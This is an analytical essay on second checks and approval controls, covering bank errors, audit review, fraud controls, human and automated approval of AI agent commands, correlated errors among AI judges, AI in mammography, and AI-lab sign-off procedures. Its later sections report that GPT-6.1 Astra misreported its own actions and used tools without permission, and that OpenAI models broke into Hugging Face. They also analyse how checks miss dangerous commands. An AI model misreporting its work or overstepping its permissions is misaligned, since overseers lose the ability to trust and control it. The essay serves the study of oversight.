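The number of warnings, 711, was a sign that something was badly wrong, but it didn't make the order any harder to send, because the trader could dismiss them all with one button. The software should have given the most useful warning, that the whole basket exceeded $100 million, but without the price feed it could only report that it had no total. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to read even that.

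Traders also learn from experience that most warnings don't matter. Suppose one order in 10,000 is a serious mistake, and warnings appear for every mistake and for 20% of correct orders. About 2,000 orders then produce a warning, and a trader who dismisses every warning is wrong only once. If warnings appeared for only 0.1% of correct orders, about one in 11 would be real, and they would be worth reading. The regulators don't report how often this desk's warnings were false, but large orders were normal there. The client request that led to the trade was worth about $1 billion.

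The number of warnings can't fully explain the error, because the last box was short and showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader may have clicked through it out of habit after dismissing another box, or may have relied on the earlier check that showed 58 million. Either way, a shorter list of warnings might not have prevented the mistake.

A hard block on the total would have stopped the mistaken order without relying on anyone's attention. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, and by 2022 that block cancelled any basket worth more than $4 billion. The London desk added the same limit 11 days after the incident. A limit almost 70 times the size of the intended order would rarely block this kind of trade, and a bank could let a second person lift it when a genuine order was larger.

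Two teams were also supposed to notice unusual orders while the firm was executing them. The staff who normally monitored these trades were on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the order. That desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders but didn't escalate them. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market and ringing other desks to find out why it was falling. The second team's system filtered out all but eight of 234 alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

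The trader who made the error was the first to find it. A separate risk system should have shown that the firm would gain if about $1 billion of shares rose in value. Instead, it showed that the firm had sold $800 million more in shares than it owned, and that this figure was growing quickly. As in the $81 trillion case, looking at the result exposed an error that people had missed when looking at the entry.

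Routine audits of these controls had produced mixed results. In June 2018, internal auditors tested 19 controls in this part of the business and judged that all of them operated effectively but that four were badly designed. A control can operate exactly as its rules prescribe and still fail to stop a serious error, just as nurses can complete every required double check and miss a wrong dose. The firm also received repeated warnings about weak trading controls in other audits and in feedback from the Prudential Regulation Authority.

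One safeguard had also weakened. The trading system suspended sales of a stock if its price moved by more than a set percentage. Staff raised this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident two years later. The firm then returned it to 5% within four days.

All three failures began with an unusual procedure. Citibank's staff had to pretend that Revlon was repaying its loan, the payments employee had to use an unfamiliar screen, and the trader had to work without the usual tool. Staff have the least practice with such transactions, so errors are more likely and checkers find them harder to recognise. A bank could reasonably ask for a more independent check when someone uses a workaround, and a lighter one for routine payments.

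### Reviewers with different knowledge

A second checker may also catch errors the first missed because the two know different things. In an audit, a senior accountant typically reviews the working papers of more junior staff, and a manager then reviews them again. In *Error Detection by Industry‐Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review* (2002), Owhoso, Messier and Lynch had seniors and managers search for errors individually, then combined their results into teams. The seniors found more mechanical errors, such as figures that don't add up, while the managers found more conceptual ones, such as an unsuitable accounting method.

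A made-up example shows how much this could help. Suppose half of the errors are mechanical and half conceptual. A senior misses 20% of the mechanical errors and 50% of the conceptual ones, while a manager misses 50% of the mechanical errors and 20% of the conceptual ones. Each misses 35% overall. If they work independently, together they miss 10% of each kind. Two seniors working independently would miss 4% of the mechanical errors and 25% of the conceptual ones, or 14.5% overall. The mixed pair therefore misses about a third fewer errors.

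These teams were hypothetical, so the experiment can't show what happens when a manager knows that a senior has already reviewed the file. She might read just the figures less carefully, which would be sensible if the senior checks them better, or she might read the whole file less carefully. The result is better evidence about whom to pair than about how well real pairs perform.

*An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review* tests whether each reviewer should look only for the errors she is good at finding. In the experiment, 35 managers and 39 seniors reviewed a realistic set of working papers. Half of them looked for particular kinds of error and the other half looked for everything. A summary in the Journal of Accountancy, apparently of the same experiment, reports that the specialised reviewers took longer on average and had a higher error rate. The researchers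 recommended that seniors and managers both review everything.

This is consistent with the finding that seniors and managers have different strengths. A reviewer may need to understand the whole file to tell whether one part is wrong, and a reviewer told to ignore conceptual problems may miss one she would otherwise have noticed. All 74 participants worked for one firm, so specialisation might still help elsewhere. But for payments, the experiments support choosing approvers with different backgrounds and having each review the whole transaction.

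### Fraud and missing controls

The checks at Citigroup failed to catch honest mistakes, but banks and companies also require two people to approve payments in order to stop theft. They often separate duties too, so that an employee who can approve a payment can't also change the supplier's bank details or reconcile the accounts afterwards, and would need an accomplice to steal.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly collects cases of people defrauding the organisations they work for. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The accounting firm PBMares lists the main weaknesses that investigators identified:

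| Main weakness | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| No internal controls | 33% |
| Someone overrode existing controls | 19% |
| No management review | 18% |

The first figure doesn't mean that controls would have prevented a third of the frauds, because an investigator who already knows how a theft happened can usually name a control that would have stopped it. The survey also leaves out organisations that lacked the same control and had no fraud, so it can't show how much the control reduces the risk.

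In about one case in five, someone overrode an existing control, and presumably this was often someone with enough authority to do so. A second signature offers little protection against a manager who can tell the other signatory what to sign.

The survey also compares losses between victims that had a given control and victims that didn't. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, from another accounting firm, lists the five controls with the largest differences:

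| Control | Lower median loss where the control existed |
|---|---|
| Management review | 55% |
| Proactive data monitoring | 53% |
| Formal code of conduct | 50% |
| Surprise audits | 50% |
| Job rotation and mandatory holidays | 49% |

These numbers are suspiciously similar. A code of conduct can't block a payment, yet it seems to reduce losses almost as much as having managers review the accounts. The most likely explanation is that well-run organisations tend to have all five controls, along with better staff, better software and other advantages, so the figure for each control includes the effects of the other controls and advantages.

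Even a fair comparison of median losses could mislead, because controls affect which frauds are discovered. Suppose a company suffers five frauds, of $20,000, $40,000, $100,000, $200,000 and $400,000. Without management review, it discovers only the three largest, with a median loss of $200,000. With review, it discovers all five, and the median is $100,000. Review appears to have halved the typical loss, although the frauds were just as large. Real reviews probably do end some frauds early, but the survey can't separate that benefit from this statistical effect.

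Frauds involving several people tend to be larger. According to ACFE's *Reporte a las Naciones 2026* (2026), the median loss was $324,000 when three or more people took part and $55,000 when one person acted alone. Colluding employees can defeat separated duties, as pairs of officials did in the bribery experiments, and this may let them steal more, and for longer. But the comparison doesn't prove this, because a large theft may need several people for practical reasons, and someone planning a small one has little reason to share the proceeds.

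Comparing American listed companies that have strong controls with those that have weak ones would raise a similar difficulty. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers must assess their company's controls over financial reporting and disclose any material weakness, meaning a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go uncaught. Poor separation of duties can be such a flaw. But companies that disclose a material weakness may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as size. Porte Brown notes that weak controls tend to be common among smaller organisations.

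Small size could by itself lead to bad accounts. A company with three people in its finance department may be unable to separate their duties and may also lack anyone who understands a difficult accounting rule. If its accounts contain more errors than a larger company's, some of those errors would have occurred even with a second signature on every payment. A researcher could isolate the effect of separating duties by following similar companies before and after an outside change forced some of them to do it.

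### Catches that nobody records

The Citigroup cases show that two or three approvals can fail together, but not how often they do. If the second official had noticed the extra zeros in April 2024, the payments employee would have corrected them and newspapers would not have reported the error.

Public losses don't show how many errors a second check catches. Suppose one bank employee gets 100 payments wrong and a second catches 95 of them. Later controls reverse four of the other five, and the last causes a loss that becomes public. The second check stopped 95% of the errors, but anyone who knows only about the public loss will think it failed. The public record would look the same if the second employee had caught only 50 of the errors and later controls had reversed 49.

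Near misses would help to fill this gap, but few outsiders know about them. Gandel and Franklin report that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 in 2023, meaning cases where it processed the wrong amount but recovered the money. Former regulators and bank risk managers told them that near misses this large were unusual in the industry. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there is no reliable count from other banks to compare with Citigroup's. These figures also exclude errors that a second employee caught before the bank processed the payment.

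The three cases are also an unusual selection. The Revlon payment became public because lenders refused to return the money, the trading error because it coincided with a fall in European markets, and the $81 trillion credit because a newspaper obtained an internal account. All three happened at the same bank, whose regulators had already criticised its controls or soon would. The cases help show how checks fail, but another bank's checks might fail much less often or for different reasons.

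Banks could test second checks more easily than hospitals can, because a wrong payment usually leaves accounts that don't match. A bank could randomly assign small, reversible payments to one approver or two, then compare how many errors the accounts team found afterwards. It could also test approvers who see only the original instruction and the amount about to leave the bank. The experiment would measure how well second checks catch ordinary mistakes, but it wouldn't reveal much about theft, because employees might behave better when they knew the bank was studying their payments.

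## People and AI models as checkers of AI work

Banks rarely reveal how many errors their second checks catch, but the AI company Anthropic has published such figures for people who approve the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in a series of steps. Its agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software on a user's computer. Until August 2026, users normally had to approve or reject a command before Claude Code ran it.

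### Approving an agent's commands

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. But when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic infers that many users approve commands by reflex.

Users may well approve commands with little scrutiny, but a high approval rate doesn't prove it. Suppose ten of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A user who stops exactly those ten approves 99%, while one who rejects 30 commands at random approves 97% and will probably stop none of the dangerous ones. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove it either. People can reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, which must happen far more often than an agent tries to delete the wrong database.

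The 97% also leaves out commands that users have stopped checking. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Users let the agent run without approvals more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from an earlier Anthropic study, that new users do this in about 20% of sessions. A summary of the same study on jc-aiwiki, a less reliable source, puts the share above 40% for people who have used the agent about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for newer users. They may be watching the work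 and stepping in when something looks wrong, instead of approving each step. That could be a better use of their attention, but the figures don't measure how many dangerous actions they catch.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that Anthropic had built to replace the prompts blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

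The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The decline during sessions might also be partly due to differences in who reached the later prompts. Unless Anthropic randomised when the dangerous command appeared, testers who clicked through quickly may have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study while announcing that the automated check would become the default. Still, these problems would have to be severe to explain a gap between 14% and 89%.

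These testers would also have added little to the automated check. It missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. Together, the two would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone. Their misses were only weakly correlated (about 0.09, by a rough calculation from Anthropic's counts), but a second checker who makes different mistakes still adds little if she catches almost nothing.

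The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the automated check is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still lets 11% of dangerous commands through. Anthropic hopes the check will let agents work unattended for longer, which would give them more opportunities to do damage. If an agent attempted eight times as many dangerous commands as before, the check would let through about as many as the testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which they may do better if they haven't just approved 50 harmless commands.

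### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Programmers have long used a form of maker-checker. A developer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before the developer merges it into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to these reviews at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI.

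The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The company's total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but its number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
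|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers seem to have made as much effort as before but spread it over far more code. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Because there were so many more pull requests, the total number with a human comment rose by about two-thirds.

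Reviewers also didn't seem to review AI-written code less strictly. After the target was announced, a developer's AI-authored pull requests were as likely to receive a human review as her other pull requests from the same month, and received about 9% more comments, after adjusting for size.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly. This is reasonable evidence that quality at the company didn't suddenly collapse, but much weaker evidence that its reviews were still working.

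One reason is that the revert rate also depends on how good the code was before review. Suppose 1,000 pull requests written by people contain 100 serious bugs and reviewers catch 40, while 1,000 written with AI contain 70 and reviewers catch 10. In both cases 60 bugs get through, so the revert rate could stay the same even though the share of bugs that reviewers catch fell from 40% to 14%.

Reverts also count only problems that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. Developers can submit a bug fix instead, and the researchers estimate that bug fixes grew 2.6-fold per developer while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones, but they found that in the two weeks after an AI-authored pull request, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. However, a security hole or a confusing design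 can go unnoticed for years, and most of the AI-written code was only a few months old when the study ended.

The company could learn more by picking some merged pull requests at random and paying experienced developers to review them thoroughly. If they found as many serious bugs in reviewed code as in unreviewed code, the ordinary reviews were catching few of them.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers a larger sample of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests each quarter. People reviewed about 80% of those without traceable AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests a few prolific contributors caused it. Among a group the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before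 AI agents were in use.

Human comments per thousand lines declined for every kind of pull request, including those without traceable AI use. Reviewers may have paid less attention to all code. But developers can use AI without leaving a trace, and automated reviewers may have made some human comments unnecessary.

### Models that make the same mistakes

When an AI model reviews code that another model wrote, the check is less useful if both models tend to miss the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly. Across 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

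The rate was higher for models from the same company and for pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. It can be higher still in a specialised subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

This measure starts with questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail together. Other researchers have used the correlation r, the same measure as for two nurses, and converted it into a number of effective votes. If n judges have errors that correlate at r, their average vote is about as informative as that of

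n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Ten judges count as ten if r is 0 and as one if r is 1. However many judges one adds, the number can't exceed 1/r.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to models that judged how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from or contradicts the other. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar calculation for models that checked product data for online shops. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models that chose the better of two responses. It compared small open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with three leading commercial models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

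| Judges | Number | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three leading models were each right 91 to 93% of the time. If two such models each miss 8% of errors and their misses are correlated at r = 0.56, the second will miss about 60% of the errors the first missed. A second check would therefore catch about 40% of the remaining errors, which is useful but far less than the 92% it would catch if the models' misses were independent. This calculation assumes that both models are judging someone else's work. The correlation could be different when one model checks another's own work.

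A correlation of 0.56 may also overstate how many mistakes the models share, because some of the reference answers could be wrong. Suppose 4% of them are, and each judge independently makes mistakes on 4% of cases. Every judge will appear about 92% accurate, and their errors will appear to correlate at about 0.46, because a wrong reference answer makes every judge that answered correctly look wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong reference answers made little difference, but they report this only for the ten small judges, which already made so many mistakes that a few more had little effect on the result.

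Checking work with a model from a different company doesn't seem to help much. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small one was only 0.07, but the small models were right only two-thirds of the time. A mixed panel of 11 models effectively had more independent votes than the three leading models but was slightly less accurate (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

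A panel can do worse than its best member. On Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best model was right 91%. Kohli's panel of nine did no better than its best member, but the panel in *SynthAVE* beat every individual judge. Voting probably works better when the judges are about equally good, because otherwise the weaker ones can outvote the best. The comparison is also a little unfair to panels, since nobody knows in advance which model will be best.

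Unanimity among models is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have all been wrong together.

Kim and colleagues found a related problem when one model grades another. The grader overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. A more promising check would give the second model information that the first didn't use, such as the results of running the code, which would reveal a crash even if both models had judged the code correct.

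### Two radiologists, or fewer with AI

Breast screening provides much better evidence on combining people with AI. Researchers have randomised more than 100,000 women, and within about two years they can count many of the cancers that screening missed. However, the AI checks X-ray images rather than another AI system's work.

In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first readers of 99,013 mammograms called back 2,928 women for further tests and found 616 cancers. Second readers, who couldn't see the first reader's decision, called back another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, an increase of 13%. The second readers raised between six and seven false alarms for each extra cancer they found, compared with fewer than four for the first readers.

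In an English analysis described in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, double reading with a third reader to settle disagreements found more cancers and called back fewer women than single reading would have. But the cancers that only the second reader found were smaller and less aggressive, and some might never have caused harm. Two readers also miss many cancers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Germany's double-reading programme detected only about 70% of them between 2011 and 2016.

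The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of the second reader's job. Software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

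*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* includes the detection and workload results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
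|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%). Their interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The limit set in advance was a 20% increase, so the trial narrowly met its target.

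The gain in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have been found within two years without AI. Finding them early may have helped some women, while others may have had treatment they didn't need. Sensitivity rises in either case, and would have reached about 78% even if the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000.

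Even so, the trial is strong evidence that a screening programme can drop most second human readings without finding fewer cancers if it adds good software. It can't show what would happen if a programme dropped those readings without adding the software, or if two radiologists used the software for every mammogram.

Part of the explanation may be that the software sent the second radiologist the images most likely to show cancer. About 90% of mammograms in the trial went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In Norwegian data, the same version of the software gave its highest score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If the Swedish figure was similar, the tenth of mammograms that got a second reader contained cancer almost nine times as often as an ordinary batch. That higher rate should have reduced the low-prevalence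 effect.

The software gave the same score to only 45% of the interval cancers in Norway, so it was much more likely to miss a cancer that the radiologists had also missed. Some of those tumours must have been invisible or not yet there. Catching 45% of the cancers that two people missed would still be valuable. It is also far better than the result at Anthropic, where testers caught only 5% of the dangerous commands that the automated check had missed.

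The radiologists could see the software's assessment, so theirs was a primed check. The trial shows that a primed check can work well, at least over the 20 months of enrolment. Radiologists could come to rely more on the software after years of use, as people did with a reliable human partner in one of the Berlin experiments.

Results from routine practice are also encouraging. In a German study of 463,094 women, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when AI was used and 5.7 when it wasn't. In Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and false alarms fell. These comparisons weren't randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists might explain part of the improvement.

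### Two people to confirm an identification

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies the four-eyes principle to one use of AI, remote biometric identification. An example is software that identifies people by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation that uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is who she claims to be, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face.

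The two-person requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it counts as disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those fields could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the requirement may be absent where a mistake would do the most damage.

Under the Act's preamble, one of the two people can be the system's operator, and automatic logs may be enough to record their separate checks. The word "separately" suggests an independent check, but the article doesn't bar the second person from knowing the first person's answer. Both people also start from the match the software proposed, which primes them in the same way.

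People who check face recognition matches are likely to make the same mistakes as the software. The software searches the database for the most similar face, so a false match will often look like the person in the footage.

The requirement doesn't apply yet, so there is no evidence of its effect in use. Once it does, the logs could show how often the second person disagrees with the first, but not how many false matches both people confirmed, unless organisations mix in some matches they already know to be wrong.

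## What the evidence implies for committees that approve greater AI autonomy

A person who confirms a face recognition match decides about that match alone, whereas a committee that gives an AI system more autonomy decides in advance about thousands of actions that nobody will then approve one by one.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to fix faults in its billing software, and an engineer approves each change before it goes live. The engineers ask a committee of three to let the agent make small changes without approval. If the agent makes 1,000 of these changes a month and one in 500 corrupts customers' bills, granting the request lets through about two bad changes a month until somebody notices.

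Refusing the agent autonomy wouldn't stop both bad changes. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers rejected fewer than one in seven of the dangerous ones. If the engineers do no better, they will approve on average about 1.7 of the two bad changes, which will then go live. The committee therefore has to compare the agent acting alone with how engineers approve changes in practice. It may decide that both options are poor, and that the company should first add automatic tests and a quick way to undo changes.

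The committee also needs to know what it is approving, since a model can be given more autonomy without being changed. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the safety documentation for its GPT-6 Astra model to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A committee that had approved a model for answering questions would still need to decide whether it should work all day with access to someone's accounts. A useful request would list the actions the agent may take, the systems it may control, and the person who can withdraw permission.

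### Who signs off at Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest published procedures cover decisions to release a model or to use it inside the company. Anthropic's procedure is in its Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026), which sets out its rules for managing catastrophic risks. Internal experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

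The policy comes closest to a decision about autonomy in its rules for models that Anthropic uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Risk Reports must cover these models, but Anthropic publishes the reports only every three to six months. It can start using such a model between reports and explain the decision in the next one. If the model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed publicly, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant deployments, but much of the wider scrutiny may come after Anthropic has started using the model.

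The board and the Trust have to give explicit approval in one situation, when marginal-risk reasoning plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a company's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February 2026 version, describes the requirement as covering decisions that rest partly on this argument. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means, so one of the two people whose decision the board would check may also decide whether the argument played a large enough part to require that check.

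OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates advice from decisions. A group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation or call for stronger protections.

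The board committee has more power than the advisory group. Quartz reported that it can, together with the full board, delay a release until OpenAI resolves safety concerns. But the company's leaders brief it on the safety evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. The committee therefore hears about a model from the people whose decision it oversees, much as a nurse in a primed check hears about a syringe from the colleague who filled it. Zico Kolter, who directs a machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was its first chair as an independent committee, so it has at least some of the expertise it would need to ask for more than the briefings.

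These arrangements may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework and introducing monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training: the break-in by OpenAI's models at the developer platform Hugging Face, and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* sorts the company's safeguards by stage, from sandboxes during research to alignment tests and close monitoring once its own staff use a model. Safeguards at these early stages matter for autonomy because an agent can do damage inside the company long before anyone considers releasing it.

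Both companies also want outsiders to check their work. According to a Russian news article, *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026), OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September 2026. The assessors would work independently of release schedules and examine whether evidence supports the company's safety claims, whether its safeguards and tests work, and what caused serious incidents. OpenAI was still discussing pilot projects with several organisations, so this was still a plan.

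Anthropic must commission an external review when a Risk Report covers models that have crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review. The reviewers publish their criticisms, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision.

### The refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra

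OpenAI has refused to release at least one model that would have given AI agents more autonomy. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release that October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had built the model to handle complex tasks with less human supervision, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

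Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Journal's report, describes two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that might have been unsafe. Both faults matter more as people supervise an agent less, because they have to rely on its own reports and on its willingness to stop.

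It is unclear who made the decision. Ray and Reporter.gr attribute it to the company and quote Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, but don't mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. Under the Preparedness Framework, the leadership would normally decide after hearing from the advisory group, and that may have happened here. But the advisory group could have recommended release and been overruled, the board committee could have intervened, or everyone could have agreed as soon as they saw the test results.

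If the developers wanted to release the model and a reviewer stopped them, the second check worked because the reviewer had the power to refuse. If everyone agreed to withhold it, the test results led to the decision, and a single careful manager might have made the same one. OpenAI could show which happened by publishing what each body recommended and when, without revealing anything about how the model works.

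The decision was also easier than many decisions about autonomy will be, because reviewers could compare the model with a predecessor. They could see that it performed worse on two safety measures without having to agree on the right standard. Reviewers will have no such comparison when an agent receives a kind of permission that no earlier agent had. Even in this case, Free Press Journal notes that the original report didn't identify the two evaluations, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was.

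No one can know whether the refusal prevented harm, because OpenAI, like a bank that turns down a borrower, won't find out what would have happened if it had said yes. Users did lose improvements, since GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing demanding tasks. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up when it meets an obstacle.

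High capability alone didn't lead to a refusal. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, although it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that such a model, with the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded to that danger with stronger safeguards. A committee should probably consider what an agent can do separately from whether it stays within its permissions.

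The refusal applied to the public release. In a statement quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain said OpenAI wanted models to be safe inside the company too, but that it had "an extremely high bar" for shipping them to users. This leaves open what GPT-6.1 Astra may do for OpenAI's own staff, who might give it access to more sensitive systems than most customers would.

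### Three reviewers who read the same file

On the committee deciding about the billing agent, each of the three members misses 30% of serious defects, and any one of them can block the request. If their misses are independent, 0.3³, or 2.7%, of serious defects get past all three members.

Now suppose that 20% of serious defects leave no trace in the file that all three read. Perhaps the developers never tested the agent on refunds, and the file doesn't mention refunds. Each member still misses 30% overall, so she misses 12.5% of the defects the file does reveal (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3). If those misses are independent, the share of defects that gets past all three is

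0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202

The committee misses about 20%, more than seven times the rate in the first calculation, although no member has become less careful. The correlation between any two members' misses is about 0.58, close to the 0.56 among the leading AI models that judged the same answers.

The table shows how much various changes would help or hurt.

| Committee | Serious defects missed |
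|---|---|
| One member | 30.0% |
| Two members | 21.3% |
| Three members | 20.2% |
| Ten members | 20.0% |
| Three members, each missing 25% of the visible defects | 21.3% |
| Three members, two of whom must object to block a request | 23.4% |
| Three members, one of whom finds half of the hidden defects by testing the agent | 10.2% |

The third member raises the share of defects the committee catches by about one percentage point, and seven more would add almost nothing. Doubling each member's miss rate for visible defects lowers that share by only one point. But if one member tests the agent herself and finds half of the hidden defects, the committee misses half as many defects. An AI model could do some of that testing, but it would help little as a fourth reader of the same file.

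These results depend on the invented figure of 20%. If the file hid only 2% of defects, and members missed 30% overall as before, the committee would miss about 4.3%, and careful reading would matter much more. Nobody knows the real figure for AI systems, but there is reason to think it isn't negligible. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported its own actions, so a file based on its reports would have hidden some of its faults.

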